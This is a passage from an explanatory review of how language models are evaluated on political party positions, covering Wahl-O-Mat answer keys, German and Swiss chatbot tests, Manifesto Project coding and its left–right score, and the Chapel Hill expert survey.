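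Gudiño-Rosero checked the agents against speeches instead. Each agent read its party's press release on a proposal that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, and wrote a sentence on how well the text represented its views. Software converted the sentence into a rating from 1 to 5. A second rating came from a model that had read the same lawmaker's speeches on that proposal. The second column of this table shows how closely the two ratings agreed:

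| Party | Correlation between the ratings | Proposals improved, judged by agents | Proposals improved, judged from speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 0.68 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 0.54 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| Free Democrats | 0.43 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| The Centre | 0.25 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 0.22 | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |

The speech-based ratings account for 46 per cent of the variation in the agents' ratings for the Social Democrats, but only 5 per cent for the Swiss People's Party (squared correlations). Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservatives' views may be more varied, or that right-wing speakers' positions may be harder to extract because they more often describe problems than demand particular measures. The models' training data may also contain less about right-wing parties.

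The agents could represent conservatives accurately and still show a low correlation. If nearly all of a party's lawmakers agree with its press release, their true ratings will be almost the same, and the small differences between them will be mostly noise. Two accurate sets of ratings could then have a correlation close to zero. The high correlation for the Social Democrats may also overstate the agents' accuracy, because the same kind of model produced both sets of ratings and may have made the same mistakes in each.

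Speeches have an advantage over votes as a reference because they contain reasons and can reveal a reluctant supporter. But they cover only the lawmakers who spoke, and where party leaders control speaking time, some dissenters never get to speak. Someone also has to decide what position a speech expresses. In the European study, even BERT, trained on thousands of earlier speeches, reached only 0.762 when it predicted a group's votes from its representative's speech. That score gives only a rough idea of how far speeches and votes can diverge, because it combines errors from misreading the speech with errors from members who voted differently from their representative.

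In Gudiño-Rosero's main experiment, the agents of each party worked out a joint statement on a proposal. The statement counted as an improvement if it represented more of the party's internal factions than the official press release did. The last two columns of the table compare results based on the agents' own ratings with results based on lawmakers' speeches in parliament. For most parties, the results were similar. For the Free Democrats, the joint statement was better on nine of ten proposals by the agents' ratings, but on only three of seven by the speech-based ratings.

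## German parties' own answers as the key for testing chatbots

Before each major election, German parties tell Wahl-O-Mat, the country's main voting advice application, where they stand on a fixed list of statements. Researchers can use these answers as the key when they test chatbots on German politics, so they don't have to interpret speeches or match votes to questions.

### How Wahl-O-Mat collects positions

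Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has run Wahl-O-Mat since 2002. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Political scientists, education researchers, statisticians and young voters draft the statements together. The parties receive the statements in advance, answer each one with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", and may add a short justification. A list usually has 30 to 40 statements. The list for the February 2025 federal election had 38, and the first was that Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily.

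Voters then respond to the same statements, and the site ranks the parties by how well their answers match the voter's. A party earns one point for an identical answer, half a point if only one of the two answers is "neutral", and nothing for an opposite answer. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) reports that people used the site more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election.

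Every party responds to the same wording at the same time, so the answers are easy to compare. The answers also cover parties that have never won a seat and so have no parliamentary voting record.

### A test of 39 models

The largest test built on these answers comes from Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity-document company, which wanted to help public offices choose a model. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) collected 4,788 answers that 64 parties gave before the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. They gave each model a party's name, the year and a statement, and asked in German how the party positioned itself. The model could reply only "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". They asked each model each question once.

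The prompt doesn't ask for the model's own opinion or tell it to play a role. In a shorter paper on the same data, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, explain that they wanted to test knowledge of the parties rather than political bias. The parties agreed with 47.5 per cent of the statements, disagreed with 39.7 per cent and were neutral on 12.8 per cent, so a program that always prints "agree" is right 47.5 per cent of the time:

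| Model or rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4% |
| Always "agree" | 47.5% |
| Random choice among the three answers | 33.3% |
| Small European models (median) | 31.2% |

The best models made 37 per cent fewer errors than the "agree" rule, but they still got about one position in three wrong. Larger models generally did better, though GPT-4o Mini beat the bigger GPT-4o. The typical small European model did worse than random guessing, perhaps because it overused "neutral" or didn't keep to the permitted answers. The ten best models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

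The headline scores combine all 64 parties, so they are hard to apply to the questions voters usually ask. With 38 statements per election, the 4,788 answers amount to 126 completed questionnaires. If six or seven parties in each election count as large, they supplied only about a fifth of the questionnaires. A model that got 90 per cent right for the large parties and 61 per cent for the small ones would score 67 per cent overall. A model that got 50 per cent right for the large parties and 71 per cent for the small ones would score the same, but it would be far less useful to most voters.

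Models don't necessarily do better on large parties, even though people write more about them. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models on the positions of parties in the federal parliament and found particularly low accuracy for those in the centre. One likely reason is that a centrist party sides with the left on some statements and with the right on others, so its answers are harder to guess from its general reputation.

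### Published answers in the training data

The parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers are public, and the agency keeps an archive of old editions. Batzner and colleagues also published their dataset online, with English translations. A model's training data may therefore include the answer key, a problem researchers call leakage or contamination.

Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the answers and gets a share *g* of the others right. Its score is then

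score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*

A model that has memorised 37 per cent of the answers and prints "agree" for the rest scores 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.475, or about 67 per cent. A model that has memorised none of them but can work out two-thirds from text about the parties gets the same score. At the next election, before anyone has published the new answers, the first model's score would fall to around 47 per cent, while the second's would stay near 67.

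Whether leakage invalidates the test depends on what the tester wants to claim. Leakage doesn't matter if the claim is that the model correctly reports what parties told Wahl-O-Mat in 2021. It is a serious problem if the tester claims that the model can represent a party on a new question, because a memorised answer is no evidence of that.

The existing data could help show whether GPT-4o Mini is repeating memorised answers. OpenAI released the model in July 2024, seven months before the parties' 2025 answers appeared. If its accuracy were much lower for 2025 than for the earlier elections, memorisation of the earlier answers would be a likely cause, although new issues and new parties could also lower it. Testers could also reword old statements or reverse their meaning. If the meaning is reversed, a model that represents a party's position correctly should reverse its answer too.

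### Chatbots built for voters

Dormuth and colleagues largely avoided the problem by testing two chatbots within a week of Wahl-O-Mat publishing the 2025 answers on 6 February. One, wahl.chat, was new for that election, and the other, WAHLWEISE, had launched before three state elections in 2024. Both search the parties' manifestos for relevant passages and pass them to a language model, which writes the reply. The new answers can't have been in the underlying models' training data, though wahl.chat also searched the web and might have found them there.

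The researchers asked each chatbot about five parties' positions on all 38 statements, using two prompts, which gave 380 replies per chatbot. One prompt offered "neutral" as an option and the other asked only whether the party agreed. wahl.chat's replies differed from the party's official answer in 25 per cent of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in 54 per cent.

Most of wahl.chat's deviations were mild. It gave the opposite of the official answer in only 5.5 per cent of cases, and in the other deviations either the party or the chatbot was neutral. Under Wahl-O-Mat's rule, which awards half a point for those, wahl.chat would score about 85 per cent instead of 75.

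WAHLWEISE's result also depends on how the researchers scored "neutral". They recorded a reply as neutral if the chatbot refused to answer, lacked context or found no clear position. Such a reply may describe the manifesto accurately, since a party can answer a Wahl-O-Mat statement on a subject its manifesto never mentions. When a party was neutral, the second prompt didn't offer the correct answer. The prompt's wording had a large effect. In 99 cases WAHLWEISE's reply changed from "agree" or "neutral" under the first prompt to "disagree" under the second, and it never changed from "disagree" to anything else.

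But these chatbots also gave answers that would be wrong whichever key was used. WAHLWEISE replied that the Social Democrats (SPD) had no clear position on military support for Ukraine, although the party had explicitly promised it in its manifesto. The liberal FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but wahl.chat inferred from the party's general enthusiasm for climate-friendly technology that it might be opposed.

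Some of the figures may have been out of date by election day. When the researchers repeated some questions between 18 and 21 February, they couldn't reproduce all their results, especially for wahl.chat.

### What a party's answer settles

If a voter asks what the SPD says about a speed limit on motorways, the party's official answer is correct by definition. The other references lack this advantage, because an expert can misplace a party and a vote can reflect a deal with a coalition partner.

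The definition covers only what the party said on that date in reply to that wording. Parties can answer strategically, as some Dutch parties have admitted doing. They can also change their minds, sometimes during the campaign. When a party amended its answers, Batzner and colleagues kept only the latest version, so a model that had learned the earlier one would lose points for giving a position the party had held.

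A party's answer also doesn't reliably predict what it will do in power. The Dutch government parties' answers matched their later votes only about half the time, and German parties, like Dutch ones, usually govern in coalitions. A chatbot that reproduced every Wahl-O-Mat answer correctly could still badly mislead a voter who asked what a party would do about motorways after the election.

"Neutral" is the hardest answer to interpret. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) chose it for a proposal to restrict the right to strike in critical infrastructure. A party might answer "neutral" because it is undecided, its members disagree, it wants a narrower version of the proposal, or it would lose votes by either agreeing or disagreeing.

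### Politicians scored against their party's answers

A party gives one answer, even if 40 per cent of its members would have given another. This is a problem when testers use that answer as the key for an individual politician.

In the first version of their study, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, told ChatGPT-3.5 that it was the leader of one of six parliamentary groups, giving the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education. They then asked it to respond to 418 statements from ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023, and compared its responses with the parties' answers under Wahl-O-Mat's scoring rule:

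| Simulated politician | Match with own party, no persona | Match with own party, with persona | Best-matching party, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolf Mützenich (SPD) | 61.6% | 66.7% | Greens, 68.2% |
| Friedrich Merz (CDU/CSU) | 54.7% | 67.8% | CDU/CSU, 67.8% |
| Katharina Dröge (Greens) | 63.5% | 70.0% | Greens, 70.0% |
| Christian Dürr (FDP) | 53.3% | 61.0% | FDP, 61.0% |
| Dietmar Bartsch (Left) | 58.8% | 65.4% | Greens, 67.1% |
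| Alice Weidel (AfD) | 43.3% | 55.9% | CDU/CSU, 63.8% |

The persona always moved the responses towards the politician's party, but only three of the six simulated politicians ended up closest to their own party. The simulation of Weidel, who leads the far-right AfD, agreed more with the conservatives and the liberals than with the AfD.

The half points inflate these percentages. A program that always prints "neutral" uses no information about the party, but it earns half a point whenever the party agrees or disagrees and a full point whenever the party is neutral. If parties were neutral as often as in the Bundesdruckerei data, this program would score 0.5 × 0.872 + 0.128, or about 56 per cent, which is at least as high as the simulated Weidel's score.

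The 2025 version of the study compares the models with neutral and random baselines. It also covers Character.ai, a service for chatting with simulated characters. Its most popular Weidel chatbot had been used in 152,400 chats, and its responses matched the AfD's answers only 58 per cent of the time. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ adapted to a persona more than Claude 3 Sonnet did.

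Some apparent errors may be correct answers. Ten of the eleven elections were for state parliaments, and the statements included one on shop opening hours in Bavaria. Merz led his party's group in the federal parliament and may have had no opinion on Bavarian shops, or a different one from the party's candidates there. The German members of parliament who rejected their own government's euro policy in 2011 would also have failed this kind of test if their real views had been scored against their party's line.

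### Correct labels and misleading answers

Before the 2021 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD disagreed with the statement that Jewish institutions need permanent police guards. The party began its justification by saying that it wanted to ensure protection permanently. A chatbot that replied only that the AfD opposed the guards would get full marks on a test that checks only whether a party agreed or disagreed, but it would leave out the party's explanation.

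In *Polistemics*, Peters and colleagues test how a model conveys a position. They took 485 justifications that parties gave to Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch equivalent StemWijzer in 2025, and had a model rewrite each as a short passage that opens with the party's position. They then gave each passage to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash and asked for the party's view. In other rounds they altered the evidence.

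Three further models judged the replies by majority vote on a list of yes-or-no questions. These cover faithfulness (whether the reply represents the evidence accurately and adds nothing), impartiality (whether it avoids praising, criticising or toning down the position) and calibration (whether it sounds only as certain as the evidence allows). The score for each kind of evidence is the average of the three:

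| Evidence the models received | Average score, Germany |
|---|---|
| The party's position, clearly stated | 97% |
| The same passage among four irrelevant ones | within 1 point of 97% |
| A distant party's position under this party's name | within 1 point of 97% |
| No passage on the subject | 86% |
| A passage that avoids taking a side | 85% |
| The party's position plus a conflicting passage | 80% |

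Across all the conditions, Claude scored 91.8 per cent, GPT 91.3 and Qwen 86.6.

Incomplete or conflicting evidence caused most of the failures. When passages conflicted, GPT and Qwen often reported only the first. That passage usually gave the party's real position, so a test that checked only labels would have marked these replies correct even though they left the voter unaware of the conflict.

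When the passage was missing, GPT always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen nearly always said the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. Of these answers, 93 per cent of Claude's and 79 per cent of Qwen's matched the party's real position. *Polistemics* counts them as calibration failures. That is debatable, because the prompt told the models to say when they couldn't find an answer but didn't forbid them to use what they had learned in training. A voter may prefer a correct answer with a warning to no answer. The argument for the stricter rule is that parties change their positions after a model's training ends, and an outdated answer will sound the same as a current one.

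The 93 per cent figure can't be compared with the 67 per cent in the Bundesdruckerei test because it covers only the questions Claude chose to answer, and only well-known parties. Peters and colleagues add that the models' training data probably ended close to the elections. Claude may have memorised the Wahl-O-Mat answers or inferred them from other material, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

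The third row of the table measures faithfulness to a source, not accuracy about real parties. The researchers attached one party's name to another party's position, and the models scored well by repeating the false claim. A high score in this row therefore doesn't show that a model represents the parties correctly.

All three models also toned down the parties' language, most noticeably for the AfD and the Left. This finding is weaker than the others, partly because the rewritten passages used words such as "massive" and "radical" at about twice the rate of the parties' own justifications. A model that softened a passage may therefore have brought it closer to the original. The judges disagreed more about softening than about the other questions on impartiality, and no human checked their verdicts.

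### Gemini as a voting adviser

A voting adviser has to report the parties' positions and compare them with the voter's. Atkinson and Saproza tested Gemini 3 Flash in this role by giving it the views of people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The views covered three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and whether climate protection or economic growth should come first. Voters had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on each issue and rated its importance from 1 to 5.

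For their reference they used a rule that recommends the party closest to the voter. If *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* the party's position and *w* the importance the voter gives the issue, then

distance = the sum over the three issues of *w* × |*x* − *z*|

The party positions come from the 2024 Chapel Hill expert survey, not from the parties' answers to Wahl-O-Mat. Gemini recommended the same party as the rule to just under 70 per cent of voters. In a second run, its recommendation changed for 15 per cent of all voters. At most one of two different recommendations can match the rule, so Gemini's average match over both runs could not have exceeded 92.5 per cent. Inconsistency therefore explains some of the mismatches, but probably not most of them.

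Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 per cent of voters, compared with about 20 per cent under the rule, and the Left to 2 per cent instead of 5. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the rule would have matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible causes. Gemini may place the CDU/CSU further from the AfD on immigration than the experts do, it may give the issues different weights, or its training data may mention the AfD more often. A recommendation combines all of these, so it can't show which is responsible. Asking Gemini to place each party on the same three scales would have tested the first explanation directly.

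Their evidence supports the claim that Gemini often agrees with a simple rule based on three issues and experts' judgements. This is narrower than their conclusion that Gemini is broadly capable of doing what Wahl-O-Mat does. Wahl-O-Mat compares voters' answers with the parties' own answers to 38 statements, so its matches could differ for a party that rejects the experts' view of it. The same caution applies to their finding that just over half of the voters would have been closer to the party Gemini recommended than to the one they chose, which also depends on the experts' placements.

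The AfD result also shows why a model's own leaning doesn't reliably predict its errors about parties. When Dormuth and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models for their own views on the Wahl-O-Mat statements, the responses matched the Greens' answers 79 per cent of the time on average and the AfD's only 28 per cent. Gemini recommended the AfD about one and a half times as often as the rule did, although those leanings might suggest a chatbot would recommend it less often. Gemini wasn't among the models they tested, however, and may lean differently.

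## Coded manifestos as the key: a test on Japanese and South Korean parties

Questionnaire answers like the German parties' exist only where a voting advice application has collected them, while manifestos exist for many more countries and elections. The Manifesto Project, a group of political scientists now based at the WZB research centre in Berlin, has been turning manifestos into numbers since 1979. The 2019 edition of its data, Volkens, Krause and colleagues' *Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)*, covers 4,456 manifestos from 1,133 parties. A tester can use these numbers as an answer key, but they mostly measure how much a party wrote about a subject. A party can write a lot about welfare without making clear which benefits it would raise.

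### From text to percentages

Under the 2002 edition of the project's handbook, *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002), coders first split the text into "quasi-sentences", each of which expresses one political idea. For example, "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" contains two. They leave out section headings and the party leader's introduction. They then put each quasi-sentence into one of 56 categories, such as "Law and Order" or "Education Expansion", or mark it as uncodable. Each category is reported as a percentage of the total number of quasi-sentences.

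The handbook includes a short passage on foreign policy that contains seven statements. The last column shows how each one counts towards the project's left–right score:

| Statement | Category | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Take new initiatives abroad | 107 Internationalism: positive | Left |
| Promote peace | 106 Peace | Left |
| Ban chemical weapons | 105 Military: negative | Left |
| Refuse cruise missiles | 105 Military: negative | Left |
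| Start talks on removing nuclear bases | 105 Military: negative | Left |
| Give more aid to developing countries | 107 Internationalism: positive | Left |
| Protect the status of refugees | 201 Freedom and Human Rights | Right |

If this were a whole manifesto, "Military: negative" would get 42.9 per cent (3/7), "Internationalism: positive" 28.6 per cent, and the other two categories 14.3 per cent each.

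### The left–right score

The project's code for the score, *RILE*, lists 13 categories as right-wing and 13 as left-wing. The other 30 count for neither side. If *R* and *L* are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing statements and *N* is the total number of statements, then

left–right score = 100 × (*R* − *L*) / *N*

The foreign policy passage scores 100 × (1 − 6)/7, or about −71, which is far to the left. Real manifestos cover many subjects, so their scores nearly always fall between −50 and 50.

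A promise to protect refugees counts as right-wing because all statements about freedom and human rights do. Other categories give stranger results. The handbook's sample texts include the 1983 manifesto of Britain's centrist Liberal/SDP Alliance. In one paragraph, the Alliance blames the Conservatives and Labour for ruining British industry, accuses Margaret Thatcher's government of leaving jobs to the market, and regrets the bitterness in the country. The handbook splits this paragraph into 12 statements. Four attack the other parties' competence ("Political Authority"), five concern national unity ("Social Harmony") and one concerns crime ("Law and Order"). All three categories count as right-wing, and the remaining two statements count for neither side, so the paragraph scores 100 × 10/12, or +83.

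Such oddities may cancel out across a full manifesto, but they don't always. Hanretty notes in *Taking measurement error seriously when comparing measures of party position* that the project's scores often differ greatly from expert surveys and have even placed the Greek Communist Party on the right.

The score also depends on how many statements in a manifesto are neither left-wing nor right-wing. *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manifesto with 200 statements, of which 100 are right-wing and none left-wing. It scores 50. If the party adds 50 statements that are neither, the score drops to 40, as though the party had moved towards the centre.

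Dividing by *R* + *L* instead of *N* would solve that problem, but a party with no left-wing statements would then get the maximum score whether it had made one right-wing statement or a hundred. Lowe and his co-authors propose the logarithm of a ratio:

position = log[(*R* + 0.5) / (*L* + 0.5)]

Unrelated statements don't affect this score, and each extra statement matters less the more a party has already written on the subject. If a party makes 10 statements in favour of European integration, going from 4 to 5 statements against it cuts the ratio of favourable to unfavourable statements by 20 per cent. If it makes 50 in favour, going from 20 to 21 against cuts the ratio by only about 5 per cent.

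### Emphasis without a position

The project's founders based the categories on saliency theory, which holds that parties rarely take opposite sides and instead compete by emphasising the issues on which voters trust them most. The most important thing to measure is then the share of text a party gives to each issue, so many categories, such as "Environmental Protection", have no opposite. Two invented parties could each give that category 8 per cent of their manifestos, one by demanding a tax on petrol and diesel and the other by promising to plant trees, and the data would show them as identical. A tester couldn't use that figure to check whether either party supports the tax.

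Some categories come in pairs, such as "Welfare State Expansion" and "Welfare State Limitation", which show a party's general direction but not its position on a particular policy. A party can write at length about expanding welfare while opposing a specific benefit.

### Ordering four parties and placing one

*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) used the project's percentages to test seven language models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The test covered ten categories and eight large parties, four from Japan's 2021 election and four from South Korea's 2020 election. The models had to answer from memory, without any manifesto text.

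In 80 prompts, the researchers named one party and one issue and asked whether the issue was a core priority for the party, a moderate focus, a minor mention or not really addressed. In the other 20, they listed a country's four parties and asked which put the most emphasis on an issue and which the least. To score the 80 single-party prompts, they sorted each issue's percentage of the manifesto into four bands, with limits at 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

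They left one misleading category, "Economic Goals", out of the main results. On the other nine, the models scored as follows:

| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party in the correct band | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one band | 58.8% | 80.7% |

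Always answering "not a stated priority" would have placed parties more accurately than the models did. Counting answers one band off as correct didn't help, because always answering "minor" would then have been right four times in five.

The models' mistakes were mostly overestimates of how much priority a party gave an issue. They called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2 per cent of cases, while the coded manifestos put only 33.7 per cent that high. But the exaggerated ratings were still useful for ranking the parties. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the bands a model had given them, the top party was the right one in 52.8 per cent of the 36 cases with a single winner. Asking the model to compare the parties directly gave the right one in 60 per cent of the same cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

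Attia and Chudziak attribute this to the text models learn from. Journalists often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but almost nobody writes that welfare fills 12 per cent of a manifesto. A model could therefore learn the order without learning the amounts. The lengths of rivers, by contrast, do appear in text. In earlier research they cite on such quantities, models' numerical estimates gave a more accurate order than their direct comparisons did.

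### How strong the evidence is

The ordering result is weaker than it looks in the table, because its baseline is too easy to beat. The baseline always picks the same party, and a Japanese party is never the right answer to a question about South Korea, so it scores below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. A fairer baseline would pick one fixed party for each country.

Nine issues in two countries make 18 questions, and the most successful party came top on four of them, or 22.2 per cent. In the other country, at least one of the four parties must have come top on three or more of the nine issues. Always naming those two parties, each in its own country, would therefore be right on 7 or 8 of the 18 questions, or 39 to 44 per cent. The models' 58.1 per cent is clearly better. But the same reasoning gives 44 to 56 per cent for the party with the least emphasis, so the models' 48.3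 per cent on that question may be no improvement.

The placement result has a different weakness, which is that the researchers told the models to say when they weren't confident instead of guessing, then gave no credit for such replies. Claude Sonnet declined 39 of 72 questions. It placed 15 of the other 33 correctly, or 45 per cent, and was more than one band out on only two. Its official score of 20.8 per cent is among the lowest in the test, but it was the most accurate model when only answered questions are counted. The questions it answered may have been easier, so its 45 per cent can't be compared directly with the baseline of 37.9 per cent.

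Attia and Chudziak then repeated the test with the correct bands for all four parties written into the prompt. Placement accuracy rose to 95.6 per cent, so the models could evidently use the four bands, and the scoring method could identify correct answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had lacked the facts, but they acknowledge that the models may instead have represented each party's emphasis reasonably well and failed to translate it into the four bands.

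The labels make this second explanation plausible. With 56 categories, the average share is about 1.8 per cent, so an issue that fills 4 per cent of a manifesto gets more than twice the average, yet it is classed as minor in the key. In a manifesto of 1,000 statements, a party could make nine separate promises about an issue and the correct answer would still be that it wasn't a stated priority. Someone who had read the whole manifesto might well choose a higher label, and so make the same kind of error as the models. Giving the models the cut-offs between labels, but not the parties' results, would help to separate the two explanations.

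The bands are also broad. A party at 4.9 per cent shares a band with one at 1.1 per cent but not with one at 5.1 per cent. Attia and Chudziak suggest repeating the test with seven or eleven levels.

The sample is small as well. The 58.1 per cent comes from 117 answers by seven models to the same 18 questions. Models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so the answers amount to much less than 117 independent tests. All the prompts were in English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The models named the party with the most emphasis 69.6 per cent of the time on the six issues where the parties differed, but only 34.2 per cent of the time on the three where all the parties fell into the same band. The second figure is too close to chance to be evidence of knowledge.

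Reading the models' replies correctly took some care. The researchers asked each model to end with a line stating its verdict in a fixed form. Based on that line, the top party in a model's comparison matched the top party in its own placements 86.2 per cent of the time. In another run without the line, software searched the prose for the party nearest to a word such as "most", and agreement appeared to be only 58 per cent. In about a quarter of those replies, the software picked the same party for both the most and the least emphasis.

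### The "Economic Goals" trap

The Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025) uses "Economic Goals" for economic statements that fit no other category, although the name suggests a category for parties with ambitious economic plans. The 2002 handbook gives precedence to any more specific category.

Suppose a party writes a manifesto of 200 statements, 80 of them about the economy. It makes 30 promises on tax incentives, 25 on infrastructure and 24 on productivity, and adds one general remark about wanting a strong economy. Only that remark counts as "Economic Goals", so the party scores 0.5 per cent and gets the label "not a stated priority". A rival with a manifesto of the same length offers no economic plan but says 22 times, in different words, that it wants a strong economy. It scores 11 per cent and gets the label "core priority".

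A model that reads the label literally will call economic goals a core priority for the first party, which is wrong according to the key. In the test, the models confidently gave this answer for parties with detailed economic programmes. Attia and Chudziak noticed the problem and reported the category separately, but a tester who hadn't read the coding rules could easily have concluded that the models had no knowledge of economic policy.

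Two of the categories they kept may cause similar trouble. One is "Middle Class and Professional Groups". Under the handbook's rules, specific policies also take precedence over social groups, so a tax cut for the middle class normally counts as a tax policy, and a low figure in this category doesn't mean that a party ignored middle-class voters. The other is category 104, which covers only favourable mentions of the military. A party that devoted a tenth of its manifesto to criticising the armed forces could get zero, because those statements belong in category 105. If a question asks only about emphasis on the military, "core priority" would be a sensible answer for that party, but it would be wrong according to the key.

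### When coders disagree

Nearly every manifesto in the data has had only one coder. In *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to code sample texts again and compared the results with the project's official coding. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler set of categories.

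A passage from a New Zealand National Party manifesto shows how disagreement arises. One sentence calls unemployment a waste and declares support for "full employment and the dignity of labour". The official coding splits it into three statements, categorised as productivity, economic goals and labour groups. The next sentence, which rejects unemployment as a tool of economic policy, is also coded under labour groups. The whole passage contains seven statements, of which two count as right-wing and two as left-wing, so it scores 0.

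Another coder could reasonably treat full employment and the dignity of labour as one economic goal, and put the next sentence in that category too. The handbook puts several British statements about unemployment under economic goals. The passage would then have six statements, two right-wing and none left-wing, and score +33.

Many such differences cancel out over a whole manifesto, but large ones can remain. The lecture slides *Day 3* (Benoit, 2011) report one of the project's reliability tests, in which the official coding gave a left–right score of 25.2 and the trained coders' median score was 5.96, a gap of about a fifth of the range that real manifestos cover. Coders also disagreed about how many statements a text contained, with a standard deviation of 19. Later research found that splitting sentences into quasi-sentences made the results less reliable without making them more valid,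 and that coders could use ordinary sentences instead.

Even if coders never made mistakes, the percentages would be somewhat uncertain, because a party could have expressed the same priorities in slightly different words. *Treating words as data with error* (Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov, 2009) estimated this uncertainty by resampling. A computer draws statements at random from a coded manifesto, allowing repeats, to build a new manifesto, then recalculates the percentages. Repeating this many times shows how much they vary. If an issue fills 5 per cent of a 200-statement manifesto, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. The plausible range is then about 2 to 8 per cent, which crosses the line between Attia and Chudziak's minor and moderate bands. With 1,000 statements, the range would narrow to between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, which still crosses that line.

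The project's defenders accept that the data contain errors but dispute how much they matter. McDonald and Budge (2014), in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, reply that the estimates have proved robust and valid in a wide range of research. They argue that one of the two existing assessments of random error greatly overstates the data's reliability and the other understates it, and they propose their own method. Members of the project also argue, in *Data quality in content analysis*, that quality tests have to suit the kind of text and the concepts researchers want to measure.

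Both sides could be right for their own purposes. Errors that cancel out across thousands of manifestos may do little harm to a study of how parties have changed since 1945. But a test of a language model on eight parties depends on each figure, and if a coder put a party in the wrong band, even a perfect model would be marked wrong on that party. Coding errors probably don't explain the models' exaggerated placements if they are random, because random errors should push some parties up and others down.

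### Manifestos as a reference

Volkens gives reasons for treating a manifesto as the best statement of what a party stands for. Party conventions usually ratify it, so it represents the whole party instead of one faction. It covers many subjects, and the party issues a new one before every election. Because the project uses the same categories everywhere, a tester can compare Japan with South Korea, or either country with its own past. Attia and Chudziak chose these two countries because they were the only non-Western Asian democracies with enough coded elections.

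But a party can leave out subjects that divide its members, and the data then show 0 per cent, just as they do for a subject on which it has no view.

A subject's percentage also depends on how many statements the manifesto contains about other subjects. A party that makes 20 statements about welfare in a manifesto of 200 gives the issue 10 per cent, which makes it a core priority in Attia and Chudziak's test. If the party repeats the same 20 statements at the next election in a manifesto of 500, the figure falls to 4 per cent and welfare becomes a minor issue. A model that reported no change in the party's commitment to welfare would then be wrong according to the key, even though the party had made the same promises.

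Few voters read manifestos, as Volkens acknowledges, and most learn about their contents through the media. Language models probably learn much of what they know about parties the same way. News coverage concentrates on what is new or controversial, so a short pledge that caused a row may get far more attention than ten pages on administrative reform. A model could then accurately describe what voters think a party cares about and still score low against the coded text. These percentages also don't measure whether the party later keeps its promises.

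## Expert surveys as the reference, and models as substitutes for experts

A manifesto contains only what a party chose to write. Political scientists who follow a country's politics can also consider votes, speeches and news reports when they place its parties on a scale. Researchers can then check a model's answers against these placements, as Atkinson and Saproza did when they tested Gemini's voting advice. Some researchers now use language models instead of experts, and usually justify this by showing that the two agree. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if models and experts both rely on the parties' reputations.

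### How the Chapel Hill survey works

*The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest wave of the survey. Between October and December 2024, 609 political scientists who specialise in parties and European integration placed 279 parties in 31 countries, with an average of about 20 experts per country. Luxembourg is missing because too few experts there completed the survey.

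Most questions use a scale from 0 to 10. Two questions added in 2024 asked whether each party wants limits on executive power and an independent judiciary. The codebook for the previous wave, Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues' *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (2020), sets out the older questions. Left–right position runs from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Experts also rate each party's support for European integration, how important the issue is in its public stance, how divided the party is on it, and how blurred its position is.

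A party's score is the average of the experts' answers. The survey team also publishes each expert's answers, so a tester can calculate the standard deviation, which measures how much the experts disagree. Suppose five of ten experts place a party at 4 and five at 6. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1. If five say 1 and five say 9, the average is still 5, but the standard deviation is about 4. A model that answers 5 matches the party's score in both cases, although in the second its answer is four points away from every expert's.

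Some countries have few expert raters. In 2019 the team contacted 1,803 experts and received 421 completed surveys, a response rate of 23.3 per cent. Only five came from Iceland, and two each from Luxembourg and Cyprus.

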